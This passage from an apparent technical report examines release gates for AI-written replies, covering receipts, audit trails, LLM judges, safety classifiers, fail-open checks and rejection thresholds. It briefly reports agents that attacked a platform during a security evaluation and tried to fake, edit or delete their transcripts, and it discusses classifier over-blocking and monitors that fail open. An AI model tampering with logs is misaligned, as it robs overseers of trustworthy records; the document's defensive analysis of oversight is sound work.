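The guarantee also requires that only the genuine issuer can create receipts, that the text does not change between the check and its release, that the storage system reports truthfully, and that no identifier is empty. Alpay and Alpay list seven cases in which the code falls short outside these conditions. For example, the rule by itself accepts a receipt that the calling program has forged. If the expected request and contract identifiers are empty, the code skips those comparisons instead of blocking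 the reply. An insurer using such a rule should make it block the reply whenever an identifier is missing.

### When the evidence has changed

The publication rule does not compare the evidence. Alpay and Alpay tested this on 65 answers that the checker had approved. The rule rejected the old receipt every time they changed the text, the request or the contract, but it accepted all 65 when they changed only the fingerprint of the evidence. Lightcap's separate rule for restoring earlier answers does compare the evidence, and it rejected all 65. Alpay and Alpay made these changes deliberately, so the test shows a gap in the rule but doesn't measure how often documents change in practice.

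A rule that checks only the text's hash, the request and the contract has the same inputs before and after the insurer withdraws a document. However it is tuned, it must give the same answer both times, so one of those answers is wrong. Adding a version identifier for the evidence to the receipt fixes this. With the identifier, the rule rejected all 65 outdated approvals and still accepted the 65 whose context had not changed.

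A version identifier depends on someone keeping the versions up to date. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) defines a stale document as a known earlier version whose hash differs from the one in the current list of documents. That definition covers a document the insurer has replaced, but the insurer's original problem was a document that may have lapsed without anyone replacing it. The hash doesn't reveal this because it stays the same as long as the file does. The insurer's identifier should therefore include the date on which the manager last confirmed the document, and the approval should expire when that confirmation does.

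The identifier should also cover only the sources the reply relies on. If it covered the whole library, an edit to a dental brochure would void every approval about surgery. Similarly, GitHub usually keeps approvals when the starting version shifts but brings in no new changes.

Evidence can also be valid and current but incomplete. In *H-CRSPV*, Miao, Dai and Li (2026) built 36 releases of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, that each omitted something the release was required to prove. A checker that verified each submitted item accepted all 36, because every item was valid. Their own system, which first compares the submission with requirements fixed in advance, rejected all 36 and accepted six complete releases. Three simpler checkers that also tested for completeness did equally well. For coverage replies, the insurer could likewise fix a list of required evidence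 that includes proof of membership, the plan's text and confirmation that the text is in force, and the assistant should not be able to shorten that list.

### Blocking, restoring or checking again

When an answer no longer matches the approved version, a gate can block it, restore that version, or have the new version checked. It can also combine the last two by publishing the new version if it passes and restoring the approved one if it fails.

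Alpay and Alpay compared these policies on 100 questions from SQuAD, a set of reading questions answered by short passages from a given text. A small model answered each question, and the checker approved or rejected the answer. A larger model then revised it, and the same checker judged the revision. Alpay and Alpay counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched one written by people, ignoring small differences in form. The checker approved 65 of the first answers, and the larger model changed 28 of them.

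| What the gate does with a changed answer | Published | Correct | Wrong | Error among published |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Publishes it under the old approval | 65 | 41 | 24 | 36.9% |
| Blocks it | 37 | 35 | 2 | 5.4% |
| Restores the approved answer | 65 | 53 | 12 | 18.5% |
| Checks it again, blocks it if rejected | 53 | 39 | 14 | 26.4% |
| Checks it again, restores the old one if rejected | 65 | 47 | 18 | 27.7% |

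Blocking had by far the lowest error rate, but it withheld 28 answers, and in 18 of those cases the approved version had been correct. Restoring the approved version gave the most correct answers. Checking again did worse because the larger model's revisions often made the answers worse, and the checker approved many of them anyway. Over all 100 questions, exact matches fell from 72% to 62% after revision.

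Under the combined policy, newly approved revisions turned nine correct answers into errors and corrected three. Compared with restoring, the difference in error is

(new errors − corrections) ÷ answers = (9 − 3) ÷ 65 = 9.23 percentage points

The 95% interval runs from −1.72 to 19.61 points, which includes zero, so the experiment does not establish that checking again is worse in general. The strict scoring also makes the gap look larger than it probably is. It counted one revision as wrong for expanding a year into a full date that the source supported. Others were real mistakes, such as leaving out one of two countries. When Alpay and Alpay gave partial credit for overlapping words, restoring scored 90.3% and the combined policy 86.0%.

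A mid-sized model then revised the answers again, and the larger model revised them once more. Under the combined policy, the error rate was 27.7% after the first revision, 23.1% after the second and 27.7% after the third. The intervals for these later rounds also include zero. In one case, a revision changed the correct answer, the sculptor Bernini, to Canova, and the checker approved it.

The formula applies to any reviser and checker. Checking again reduces errors only if the approved revisions correct more answers than they make wrong. The insurer could measure this on a sample of its own replies before choosing a policy.

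The right choice also depends on what changed. If a model only reworded the reply, the insurer can restore the specialist's version without taking more of her time. If the policy document or the customer's question changed, her version is no longer supported either, so the insurer needs a new check or must withhold the reply. Lightcap's restoration rule requires the request, contract and evidence to match. The program also records hashes of the restored and discarded text before swapping them.

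### What the record should hold

A program can use a receipt to decide whether to publish a reply, but people investigating a complaint months later need more information. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators must find out which model version was live, which instructions and settings it used, and who approved them. In many organisations, this information is scattered across configuration files, logs and emails.

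Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail, a chronological record that links technical changes to the people who authorised them and makes later tampering detectable. It records three kinds of human decision. An approval authorises something, such as a new version. A waiver permits an exception to a normal control for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a statement someone vouches for, such as that an evaluation is complete. Each entry names the decision's owner and gives the reason, the scope, any conditions, and references to supporting documents.

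Their standard entry identifies a model, a dataset and a deployment, which suits decisions about whole versions. A gate on single replies also needs the contents of the receipt. The table combines the entry and the receipt into a possible record for the insurer.

| Field | Entry for the coverage reply |
|---|---|
| Output | The full approved text and its hash |
| Request and recipient | The customer's question, her plan and her membership record |
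| Permitted use | Confirming coverage to this customer for this plan year |
| Evidence | The version of the policy document and the date of the manager's last confirmation |
| System | Model version, instructions and search settings |
| Approver | Name, role, date and time, and what the signature means |
| Decision | Approved after an edit, with the reason |
| Conditions | Void if the question or document changes, or the confirmation expires |
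| Link | The hash of the previous record |

The practice of recording what a signature means comes from the FDA's rules, which require a signed record to show whether the person was, for example, reviewing, approving or taking responsibility. Without that information, the specialist could later claim she had only checked the wording.

The record should also include the specialist's edits. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard for work shared between people and agents, records the original draft, each change and the reviewer's reason. An optional marker shows whether an edit refines the decision or replaces it. If the specialist changes "covers" to "may cover", she has replaced the decision, even though a text comparison would show only an added word and a changed verb.

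The insurer should also record the replies it releases without intervention, because a log of only blocked replies would not help a customer who complains about a reply she received. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a safety system for small language models that records every decision to let something pass as well as every block. When the system mishandled 102 of 600 test scenarios, Zhou and colleagues could use these records to find the stage at which each failure first became visible. But recording a decision does not enforce it. When they continued to log rejections of incoming requests but let the requests proceed, the share of harmful requests that the system intercepted fell from 81.5% to 54.0%.

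To make tampering detectable, Ojewale and colleagues include in each log entry a hash computed from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone alters an old entry, the recomputed hashes no longer match the stored ones. But a person who controls the whole log could alter an entry and then recompute the hashes from that point on. Brömme therefore proposes storing hashes with a service outside the control of the system that produces the records. Brömme has not tested this proposal, which responds to the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an internal security evaluation. Investigators documented agents' attempts to fake, edit or delete parts of the transcripts.

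Only the hash has to leave the insurer, which matters when the reply concerns someone's health. The insurer must still keep the text under restricted access, since nobody can reconstruct a reply from its hash. Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing as little personal content as possible and logging who reads the trail.

### What a record cannot show

A matching hash proves that a record existed in a particular form by a particular time and that nobody has changed it since. Brömme stresses that it does not prove who wrote the record, whether that person had authority, or whether the content is true. A compromised logging program could save a harmless substitute for the real record, and its hash would still match. Events that the program never captured would be missing from the record, and the hash would not reveal the gap.

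Audit trails also establish the order of events but not their causes, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge. The insurer's trail may show that the manager updated the document on Tuesday and that wrong replies began on Wednesday, but someone still has to work out whether the update caused them. It is also unclear how well people can use such records. Ojewale and colleagues built a working prototype but leave studies of how auditors use it to future research, and Zhou and colleagues did not test their records with auditors either.

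Finally, a record cannot show whether the specialist understood what she approved. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish formal sign-off from a review that questions the evidence, but both can leave the same signature. The insurer can still record indirect signs of understanding. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing review time with the time available, measuring how many planted faults a reviewer catches, and having reviewers write down their judgment before they see the machine's. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) adds rejection and correction rates, but warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, so someone also has to review individual cases.

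## Automatic checks and how often they are wrong

A benefits specialist cannot read every reply before a customer sees it, so most of the insurer's gate has to be automatic. The automatic checks can be fixed rules, trained classifiers, or language models acting as judges. AGO, the gate that Zeloni and colleagues built, starts with the rules, which take little compute and give the same result every time, and runs the language model judge last.

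### Fixed rules

A fixed rule checks the draft, and sometimes the documents behind it, and returns pass or fail. AGO's rules check that there is an answer, that the system retrieved the documents the case requires, that the sources and their versions are as expected, and that no forbidden phrase appears. Other rules scan for personal data, passwords and broken links. A missing required document, a wrong source or version, a forbidden phrase, personal data or a password blocks the case regardless of the operator's settings. For less critical checks, the operator decides whether a failure blocks the case, sends it to a person or only appears in the report. AGO stores a result for every rule it runs, including those that time out.

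Rules can check an answer's form exactly, but not its meaning. AGO can require certain terms in an answer. It ignores capitals and accents, accepts listed synonyms, and passes the answer if a set fraction of the terms appears. If the insurer required the words "plan" and "authorisation", the rule would pass both "your plan covers this only with authorisation" and "your plan covers this without authorisation". Many of AGO's rules also need an expected answer or source to compare with, which a test case has but a live customer question usually lacks.

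A rule is the right check for the insurer's ownerless document, though, because it only has to look up whether the document has a named manager and when that manager last confirmed it. A classifier or judge could not tell either fact from the draft.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier is a model that developers train on labelled examples to sort text into categories. It gives each text a score, and the operator chooses the score at which the gate acts.

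The training examples largely determine what a classifier can detect. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes classifiers trained on artificial examples, which the company generated from written rules about what its Claude models may and may not help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. Some classifiers, known as probes, use the model's activations instead of its text. They add very little computation because the model already computes the activations.

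### Language models as judges

A judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions for assessing an answer. It takes the question, the documents and the draft answer, and returns a verdict, often with a score and a short explanation. Because it needs no training examples, people can set it up quickly and may trust it too early.

AGO's judge gives three scores between 0 and 1: whether the retrieved documents are relevant to the question, whether the answer keeps to those documents, and whether it answers the question. A score passes if it reaches a set threshold. If the judge returns a word instead of a number, or a number clearly outside the range, AGO marks the check as failed and sends the case to a person. It doesn't substitute a zero, because nobody could later tell that zero from a real one. It also doesn't change a score of 5 to 1, because that would give a perfect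 score to a broken response.

These precautions deal with verdicts in the wrong form. Two 2026 studies measured how often verdicts in the right form are still wrong.

### The same model with two prompts

Alpay and Alpay tested the checker in Lightcap, the application whose receipts tie an approval to an exact text. They used 900 answers from RAGTruth, a public collection in which people marked every passage that the source material did not support. The answers came from 150 tasks, split equally among answering questions, summarising articles and turning structured data into prose. Of the 900 answers, 302 had at least one unsupported passage and 598 had none.

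Lightcap's prompt asks the model to assess several things together, including whether the answer satisfies the request, whether the evidence supports it, how it uses its sources and whether it covers the required points. Alpay and Alpay compared it with a plainer prompt that asks only whether the evidence supports every factual statement. Both prompts ran on Ministral 14B, a model with about 14 billion weights, and Lightcap's also ran on two smaller versions.

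| Checker | Unsupported answers released (of 302) | Supported answers released (of 598) | Released risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lightcap's prompt, 3B model | 301 | 588 | 33.9% |
| Lightcap's prompt, 8B model | 297 | 577 | 34.0% |
| Lightcap's prompt, 14B model | 291 | 569 | 33.8% |
| Plainer prompt, 14B model | 41 | 400 | 9.3% |
| No check | 302 | 598 | 33.6% |

With the 14B model, Lightcap's checker stopped 3.6% of unsupported answers (11) and 4.8% of supported ones (29). Because it rejected supported answers slightly more often, its released risk is a little higher than with no check. The plainer prompt stopped 261 unsupported answers but kept only 66.9% of the supported ones, compared with 95.2% for Lightcap's prompt.

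Changing the prompt lowered the share of unsupported answers released by about 83 percentage points, while moving from a 3B to a 14B model lowered it by only about 3. The prompts differ in wording, layout, output format and number of criteria, so it is unclear from this experiment which difference mattered. One plausible explanation is that an answer that does well on several other criteria gets too little scrutiny for evidence.

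Lightcap's checker approved some answers that were plainly wrong, including one that reversed who had informed whom and another that claimed a business offered amenities whose data fields were blank. The human labels are not perfect either. Two answers added similar warnings that were missing from the evidence, and the annotators marked only one. But small changes to the labels make little difference. When Alpay and Alpay stopped counting passages that the annotators had marked as implicitly true, Lightcap's checker still released 96.1% of the unsupported answers, and the plainer prompt released 13.0%.

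Whether the plainer prompt is good enough depends on what happens to the drafts it rejects. Suppose it had the same error rates on the insurer's 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are faulty. The insurer would release about 14 faulty drafts and 602 acceptable ones, so released risk would fall from 10% to about 2.2%. However, it would hold back 298 acceptable drafts along with the 86 faulty ones. If it sent all the rejected drafts to the benefits specialist, she would have 384 to read.

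Those rates might not carry over to the insurer, since they varied by type of task. On data-to-prose tasks, the plainer prompt released only 10.3% of the unsupported answers, its lowest rate on any task. Yet 26% of the answers it released were unsupported, compared with 4.8% for question answering, because nearly 62% of the data-to-prose answers were unsupported to begin with and the prompt also rejected more than half of the supported ones.

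The insurer could afford to run such a comparison itself. At list prices, all the model calls in Alpay and Alpay's study, including pilots and side experiments, cost less than $1.50 in total.

### Well-formed verdicts that carry little information

Zeloni and colleagues tested AGO's judge on RAGBench, a public collection of about 100,000 questions with retrieved documents and answers, drawn from 12 datasets. They took 100 cases from each dataset, balanced where possible between supported and unsupported answers. Two OpenAI models, the low-cost GPT-4.1 nano and the larger GPT-4o, each scored all 1,200 cases. Both models are now old, so their exact scores matter less than the gap between them and how hard that gap was to see.

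The main measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen supported answer higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and a judge that scores at random has 0.5.

GPT-4.1 nano had an AUROC of 0.603 (95% interval 0.570 to 0.634). Given one positive and one negative case, it ranked them correctly about 60 times in 100, while guessing would get 50. GPT-4o had an AUROC of 0.783 (interval 0.756 to 0.807).

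AUROC depends only on how a judge ranks answers, so it does not show how well the judge works at a particular threshold. To measure this, Zeloni and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares pass-or-fail verdicts with the labels. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the labels. With GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, the coefficient never exceeded 0.17 at any of the thresholds they tried, from 0.1 to 0.9.

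An operator reading the nano model's verdicts would have had no reason to suspect this, because every score was in the right format and within range, and the explanations were plausible. Before the reported runs, the team's audits had also found a bug that limited how many documents the judge received but raised no error. A judge can return a well-formed score even when it receives only some of the evidence, so checking the format of verdicts can't replace comparing them with known answers.

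Even GPT-4o, the better judge, had an AUROC that ranged from 0.620 on legal contracts to 0.883 on ExpertQA, one of the question-answering datasets. At AGO's usual threshold of 0.8, its Matthews coefficient was 0.618 on one dataset of web search questions but only 0.040 on one of product manuals. An insurance policy is more like a contract than a web page, so the insurer should not count on the better results.

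A small trained classifier may do as well as a large judge on a narrow task. RAGBench reports an average AUROC of 0.79 for DeBERTa, a small language model trained on the benchmark, and 0.56 for GPT-3.5 without such training. GPT-4o averaged 0.77 across the datasets in Zeloni and colleagues' test. The two studies used different samples, so the comparison between DeBERTa and GPT-4o is rough. DeBERTa also had the advantage of training on similar cases, which an insurer would first have to collect and label.

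Language models calibrated against human annotators labeled RAGBench, so the AUROC figures measure agreement with labels that people might sometimes dispute.

### Local labels before a judge may block

Because a judge's reliability varies so much by subject, AGO requires a new validation for each field of use. Until a judge has passed it, a low score from that judge may send a case to a person but may not block it. The validation works as follows:

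1. Two people independently label a set of cases from the new field and then settle their disagreements. Thirty cases are enough for a rough check, but a judge that will influence decisions needs at least 100.
2. Acceptable and faulty cases must each make up at least 30% of the set, which should also include some borderline cases.
3. The team reports how often the two people agreed. This serves as a ceiling, since a judge can hardly be expected to agree with people more than they agree with each other.
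4. The team compares the judge's scores with the labels at the planned threshold and at others, and calculates 95% intervals.
5. The judge may block only if the lower end of the interval is high enough and the interval is narrow enough, according to limits in the gate's settings.

A validation applies only to one model, one set of instructions and one threshold. If the team changes the model or its version, it has to repeat the validation.

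The requirement about intervals matters because 100 cases is still a small sample. Suppose 30 of the insurer's 100 cases are faulty and the judge catches 27 of them, or 90%. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 74% to 97%. In a pilot by Zeloni and colleagues, GPT-4.1 nano had an AUROC of 0.563 on 300 cases, with an interval from 0.495 to 0.631. Because that interval includes 0.5, the model could have been no better than chance. The larger test showed that it was slightly better.

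The set has a much higher share of faulty cases than the insurer's normal traffic, so the insurer would have to recalculate released risk using the share of faulty drafts in ordinary use. Companies that host models can also change them without notice. The insurer could detect such changes by sending the judge the same labelled cases every week and comparing the scores.

The protocol is sensible, but no one has yet shown that it reduces false releases. Zeloni and colleagues tested the judges on public data and the gate's statistical test on simulated data, but did not validate the whole gate. Even a validated judge would pass the reply based on the ownerless document, because the people labelling the cases can only check whether the reply agrees with the document. They cannot tell whether the document is in force if nobody at the insurer knows.

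### Laboratories' own classifiers

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on classifiers in large-scale use, though these classifiers check for dangerous content rather than unsupported claims. Its first constitutional classifiers, which mainly covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and computing needs by 23.7%. Anthropic reports that the next generation refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It estimates that this generation adds about 1% to the computing load, based on traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

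Most of the saving in compute comes from checking in two stages. A probe screens every exchange and sends only those it flags to a larger classifier, which reads both the user's messages and the model's response. According to United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*, the probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges, and the final decision gives 55% of the weight to the probe's score and 45% to the classifier's. Many false alarms are acceptable from the probe because a flag only leads to a closer look. Running a classifier that reads both sides on every exchange would have increased compute by about 50%. The technical paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reports that the two-stage system adds one-fortieth of that.

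A rate of 0.05% means about 500 refusals per million harmless queries. The insurer should not expect its own checks to do as well. A weapons classifier can easily clear most exchanges because few customers ask about anything like a weapon, but almost every coverage reply contains a claim that needs support.

Anthropic's experience with Claude Fable 5 shows how much a classifier's error rate depends on what it is meant to cover. Anthropic released this highly capable model to the public in 2026 with extra safeguards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch and sent them to a less capable model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that even the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch, though Fable 5 soon answered it normally. In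 August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests. That figure counts all switches, so it is not a false-block rate.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that a new, stricter classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

By September 2026, the checks on Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 covered four areas, which Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists:

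- offensive cybersecurity, such as building malware
- a large fraction of biology queries that could serve either good or harmful ends
- attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its output
- a narrow set of tasks in developing advanced language models

The checks run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger a block even if the user typed nothing unusual. False blocks were least common outside cybersecurity. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have checks for a narrower set of requests, and Anthropic also reduces false blocks on those models by using signals of how trustworthy an account is.

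Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a similar two-stage design for cybersecurity. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's but more than Opus 5's. A language model classified which sessions were purely defensive, so this comparison depends partly on that model's classifications. The card also reports that Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of harmless but sensitive prompts in Anthropic's chat application, but that test measured only the model's own refusals, without the extra classifiers.

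The definition of a false block varies as well. The system card counts only uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". The August announcement also counts very low-risk requests that fall within a deliberate safety margin. Blocking a harmless biology question in that margin is a false block under the August definition but arguably not under the card's. Either way, the person who asked gets the weaker model's answer. Anyone comparing published rates needs to know which definition the company used.

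Anthropic also has Claude judge its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a short instruction that the system adds after each response. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra processing because the system reuses stored computations from the conversation. On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, which may also be wrong.

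Self-assessment is a form of monitoring rather than a release gate, because it runs after the response and, as Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* notes, does not block anything by itself. A 1% false-positive rate is easier to accept for monitoring. Suppose 1,000 of every million conversations are harmful, an invented figure, and the stronger classifier is always right. Self-assessment would flag 780 of the harmful conversations and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 14 would be correct. Reviewers can work through the flags in order of priority, but a gate with the same false-positive rate would withhold nearly 10,000 harmless answers.

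These rates describe only the traffic that a check examines. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and logging of flagged conversations. The classifiers' measured accuracy was irrelevant to those chats. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the affected conversations for harmful biological content, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. An insurer would notice a similar gap sooner if its gate withheld any reply that lacked a stored result from every required check.

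## From check results to a decision

Suppose all the checks on the insurer's reply have run. The customer belongs to the right plan, the draft contains no stray personal data, a judge gives it 0.86 out of 1 for support, and the field for the document's owner is empty. A high score on one check cannot make up for missing evidence on another, even if their average looks good. The gate needs one rule for missing evidence and another for borderline scores.

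### Missing evidence

AGO, the version gate that Zeloni and colleagues built, does not average its results. The operator sets each check to observe, review or block, and AGO gives each test case the first of these outcomes that applies:

1. **Not evaluable:** no check returned a result.
2. **Block:** a check set to block failed, or any check on a fixed list of critical ones failed.
3. **Manual review:** any other check failed, apart from those set to observe.
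4. **Promote:** none of the above applies.

Zeloni and colleagues intend missing evidence never to count as a pass, but these four steps do not guarantee that. Suppose nine checks pass and a tenth never runs. Nothing has failed, so the case reaches the last step and passes. AGO's local rules avoid this because each one stores a result even when it times out. An insurer that copied the four outcomes would also need to list the required checks and count a missing result as a failure.

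A gate can pass because the thing it was meant to check is missing, and this seems to be common. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which examines the checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished its task, records 47 instances. A rule that every source must have an owner has the same weakness. It passes when the list of sources is empty, because no source lacks an owner.

A missing source means different things in different tasks. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims into supported, unsupported and unknown. If an answer has to rest on a supplied document and the document does not support it, the answer fails. In an open search, failing to find a source does not make a claim false, so the claim is unknown, which is still "not a favorable judgment". In the insurer's reply, the document supports the statement that the plan lists the treatment,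 but whether the document is in force is unknown.

Unknown results also affect the gate's statistics. Suppose 80 replies pass, 10 fail and 10 get no verdict because a check crashed. AGO counts only promoted cases as successes, so the pass rate is 80 out of 100, or 80%. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which proposes formal rules for controlling agents, leaves unevaluated actions out of the total, which would give 80 out of 90, or 89%. The 89% figure is misleading if checks tend to crash on difficult cases, so the insurer should publish the number of unevaluated replies beside it.

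### The owner as required evidence

AGO has no check for an accountable owner. The insurer could add one that searches its own register for the manager responsible for each document behind a reply, but nobody has tested such a check.

| What the register shows | Result | What happens to the reply |
|---|---|---|
| A manager who confirmed the document in the past 90 days | Pass | The other checks decide |
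| A manager whose confirmation has expired | Manual review | The manager confirms or replaces the document |
| No manager | Block | The insurer withholds the coverage claim until someone takes charge of the document |
| Nothing, because the register is offline | Not evaluable | The gate holds the reply and tries again, then sends it to a specialist |

A missing manager leads to a block because a benefits specialist could not resolve the problem by reading the draft.

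Even this check could pass when it shouldn't. The field might contain "to be confirmed", which would satisfy a rule that only looks for text. *Bounded Loops* found 14 such cases, where something kept its structure but lost its content. The assistant might also fill in the manager's name itself, or the check might examine only documents that are already in the register. The insurer can guard against these failures by comparing the name with its staff directory, reading the register directly and treating an unregistered document as having no manager.

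Zeloni and colleagues also distinguish evidence that someone has observed from evidence that someone has declared. A name in the register is only declared. If the manager logs in and confirms the document, the insurer has at least observed that a particular person accepted responsibility for it on a particular date.

### When a check breaks

A check can also crash, time out or return something unreadable. The gate must then fail closed or fail open.

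*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a fail-closed filter that inspects what developers send to AI coding tools, to keep confidential data from leaking. It blocks the text if its classifier takes longer than ten seconds, if the service is unavailable, or if the reply is malformed or contains an unrecognised decision. It blocks in these cases because a leak is irreversible, while a false alarm only inconveniences the developer.

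One fail-open component can prevent later fail-closed ones from working. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) describes an optional safety check in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool for its models. The check uses a model to judge whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. The model should return one of three verdicts: allow, deny or ask the user. If its reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the program returns "allow". Five of the six paths through the code allow the action. Two later guards would stop the action if they received an error, but they never do, because the first check has already turned the error into an ordinary approval. The study attributes 44% of the conflicting verdicts it found to fail-open handling.

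The insurer should therefore test the whole gate by switching off one check at a time and seeing what reaches the customer. It should also plan for outages. If the judge is offline for an hour and the gate fails closed, every coverage question from that hour will need a person to answer it or a notice telling the customer whom to call. For questions about opening hours, the insurer might reasonably let the gate fail open.

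Failing closed prevents harm only if the gate acts early enough. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* distinguishes stopping an action from letting it run and then withholding the result. If the insurer's assistant can submit claims as well as answer questions, withholding its message after it has submitted a claim does not undo the submission.

### Putting a price on errors

When every required result is present, the operator still has to choose a cut-off for the scores. C. K. Chow gave the classic rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general form of the rule, which is to decline to answer when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from declining.

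For a release gate, let p be the probability that a draft is faulty, E the cost of releasing a faulty draft and W the cost of withholding a draft. Releasing a good draft costs nothing. The expected cost of release is then pE, so the rule is:

release if p < W ÷ E

withhold if p > W ÷ E

If a wrong coverage answer costs the insurer and customer $500 and a specialist's review costs $25, the gate should release only drafts with less than a 5% chance of being faulty. At exactly 5%, the expected cost of releasing the draft equals the cost of reviewing it. If a wrong answer about opening hours costs $10, a $25 review is never worth it.

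The gate only needs to establish whether a draft's probability of being right is above a threshold, not the exact probability. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), declining is treated as a fifth as bad as an error, so a model should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. It should therefore answer whether the true figure is 88% or 96%.

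Some operators can't quantify the loss from withholding an output. Franc and colleagues show that these operators can set a maximum released risk and release as much as possible, or set a minimum coverage and make as few errors as possible. Both approaches also lead to a cut-off on each draft's probability of being faulty, though the cut-off may differ.

A limit on each draft's chance of being faulty is easy to confuse with a limit on the average chance. Suppose 800 of the insurer's 1,000 drafts each have a 1% chance and the other 200 each have a 20% chance. Assume the specialist makes no mistakes.

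| Policy | Expected errors | Cost of errors | Cost of review | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Release drafts below 5% (Chow's rule) | 8 | $4,000 | $5,000 | $9,000 |
| Release as much as possible with an average below 5% | 48 | $24,000 | $0 | $24,000 |
| Review everything | 0 | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 |

The second policy releases all 1,000 drafts, because 48 errors come to an average of 4.8%. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, recommends W ÷ E as the target for average released risk, but that is only the break-even point, where errors in the released drafts cost as much as reviewing those drafts would have. An insurer that wants an average target should set it well below W ÷ E.

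Chow's rule also needs probabilities, and a model's confidence score may not be a probability. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, had eleven models list the information each question required, rate how well they could support it, and answer only if the average rating reached a threshold. The test used 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. The models answered 13.1% of them incorrectly when given ordinary step-by-step prompting and no option to decline.

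| Threshold | Questions answered | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 10.9% |
| 0.8 | 93.7% | 10.5% |
| 0.9 | 87.6% | 8.9% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 changed very little. At 0.9, Şenol classed about 69% of the withheld answers as lost value, which suggests that only 31% would have been wrong. By Chow's reasoning, withholding those answers was worthwhile only if an error was more than about 3.2 times as bad as a withheld answer (1 ÷ 0.313).

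Developers can train a model to decline questions, but this largely fixes how often it answers, whereas a threshold outside the model can still be adjusted. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, also warn against comparing systems that answer different shares of questions. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right may be no better at declining than one that answers 80% and gets 90% right, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about.

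### Setting a threshold from labelled examples

If the scores are not probabilities, the insurer can set the threshold from drafts that people have labelled as acceptable or faulty. A group of methods called conformal risk control does this with a statistical guarantee. The guarantee holds however the scores relate to errors, but it assumes that future drafts come from the same source as the labelled ones.

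*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) introduced the original method, which Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, restates. With n labelled drafts and a target a, the operator chooses the most lenient threshold that satisfies

faulty drafts released ÷ (n + 1) ≤ a − 1 ÷ (n + 1)

The last term allows for the next draft being faulty. With 99 labelled drafts and a 5% target, the threshold may release at most four faulty drafts. The probability that the next draft is both faulty and released is then at most 5%.

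This limit applies to faulty releases as a share of all drafts. If the limit is 5% and the gate releases only half the drafts, released risk, the share of released drafts that are faulty, could be 10%. The original method cannot limit released risk directly because it requires a quantity that never rises as the gate becomes stricter. If one of ten released drafts is faulty and a stricter gate withholds a good one, released risk rises from 10% to about 11%. Angelopoulos shows that a similar guarantee holds for released risk, with a small correction, if removing one labelled example would barely move the threshold.

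Kotte uses a more cautious procedure for released risk:

1. Fix a list of possible thresholds in advance, in this case 200 evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, and drop any that would release fewer than 20 labelled examples.
2. Start with the strictest. Calculate the error rate among the examples it releases and add a margin for chance.
3. If the total is no higher than the target, accept the threshold and move to the next more lenient one. Stop at the first failure.
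4. Use the most lenient threshold accepted. If the first one fails, the procedure gives no guarantee at any threshold.

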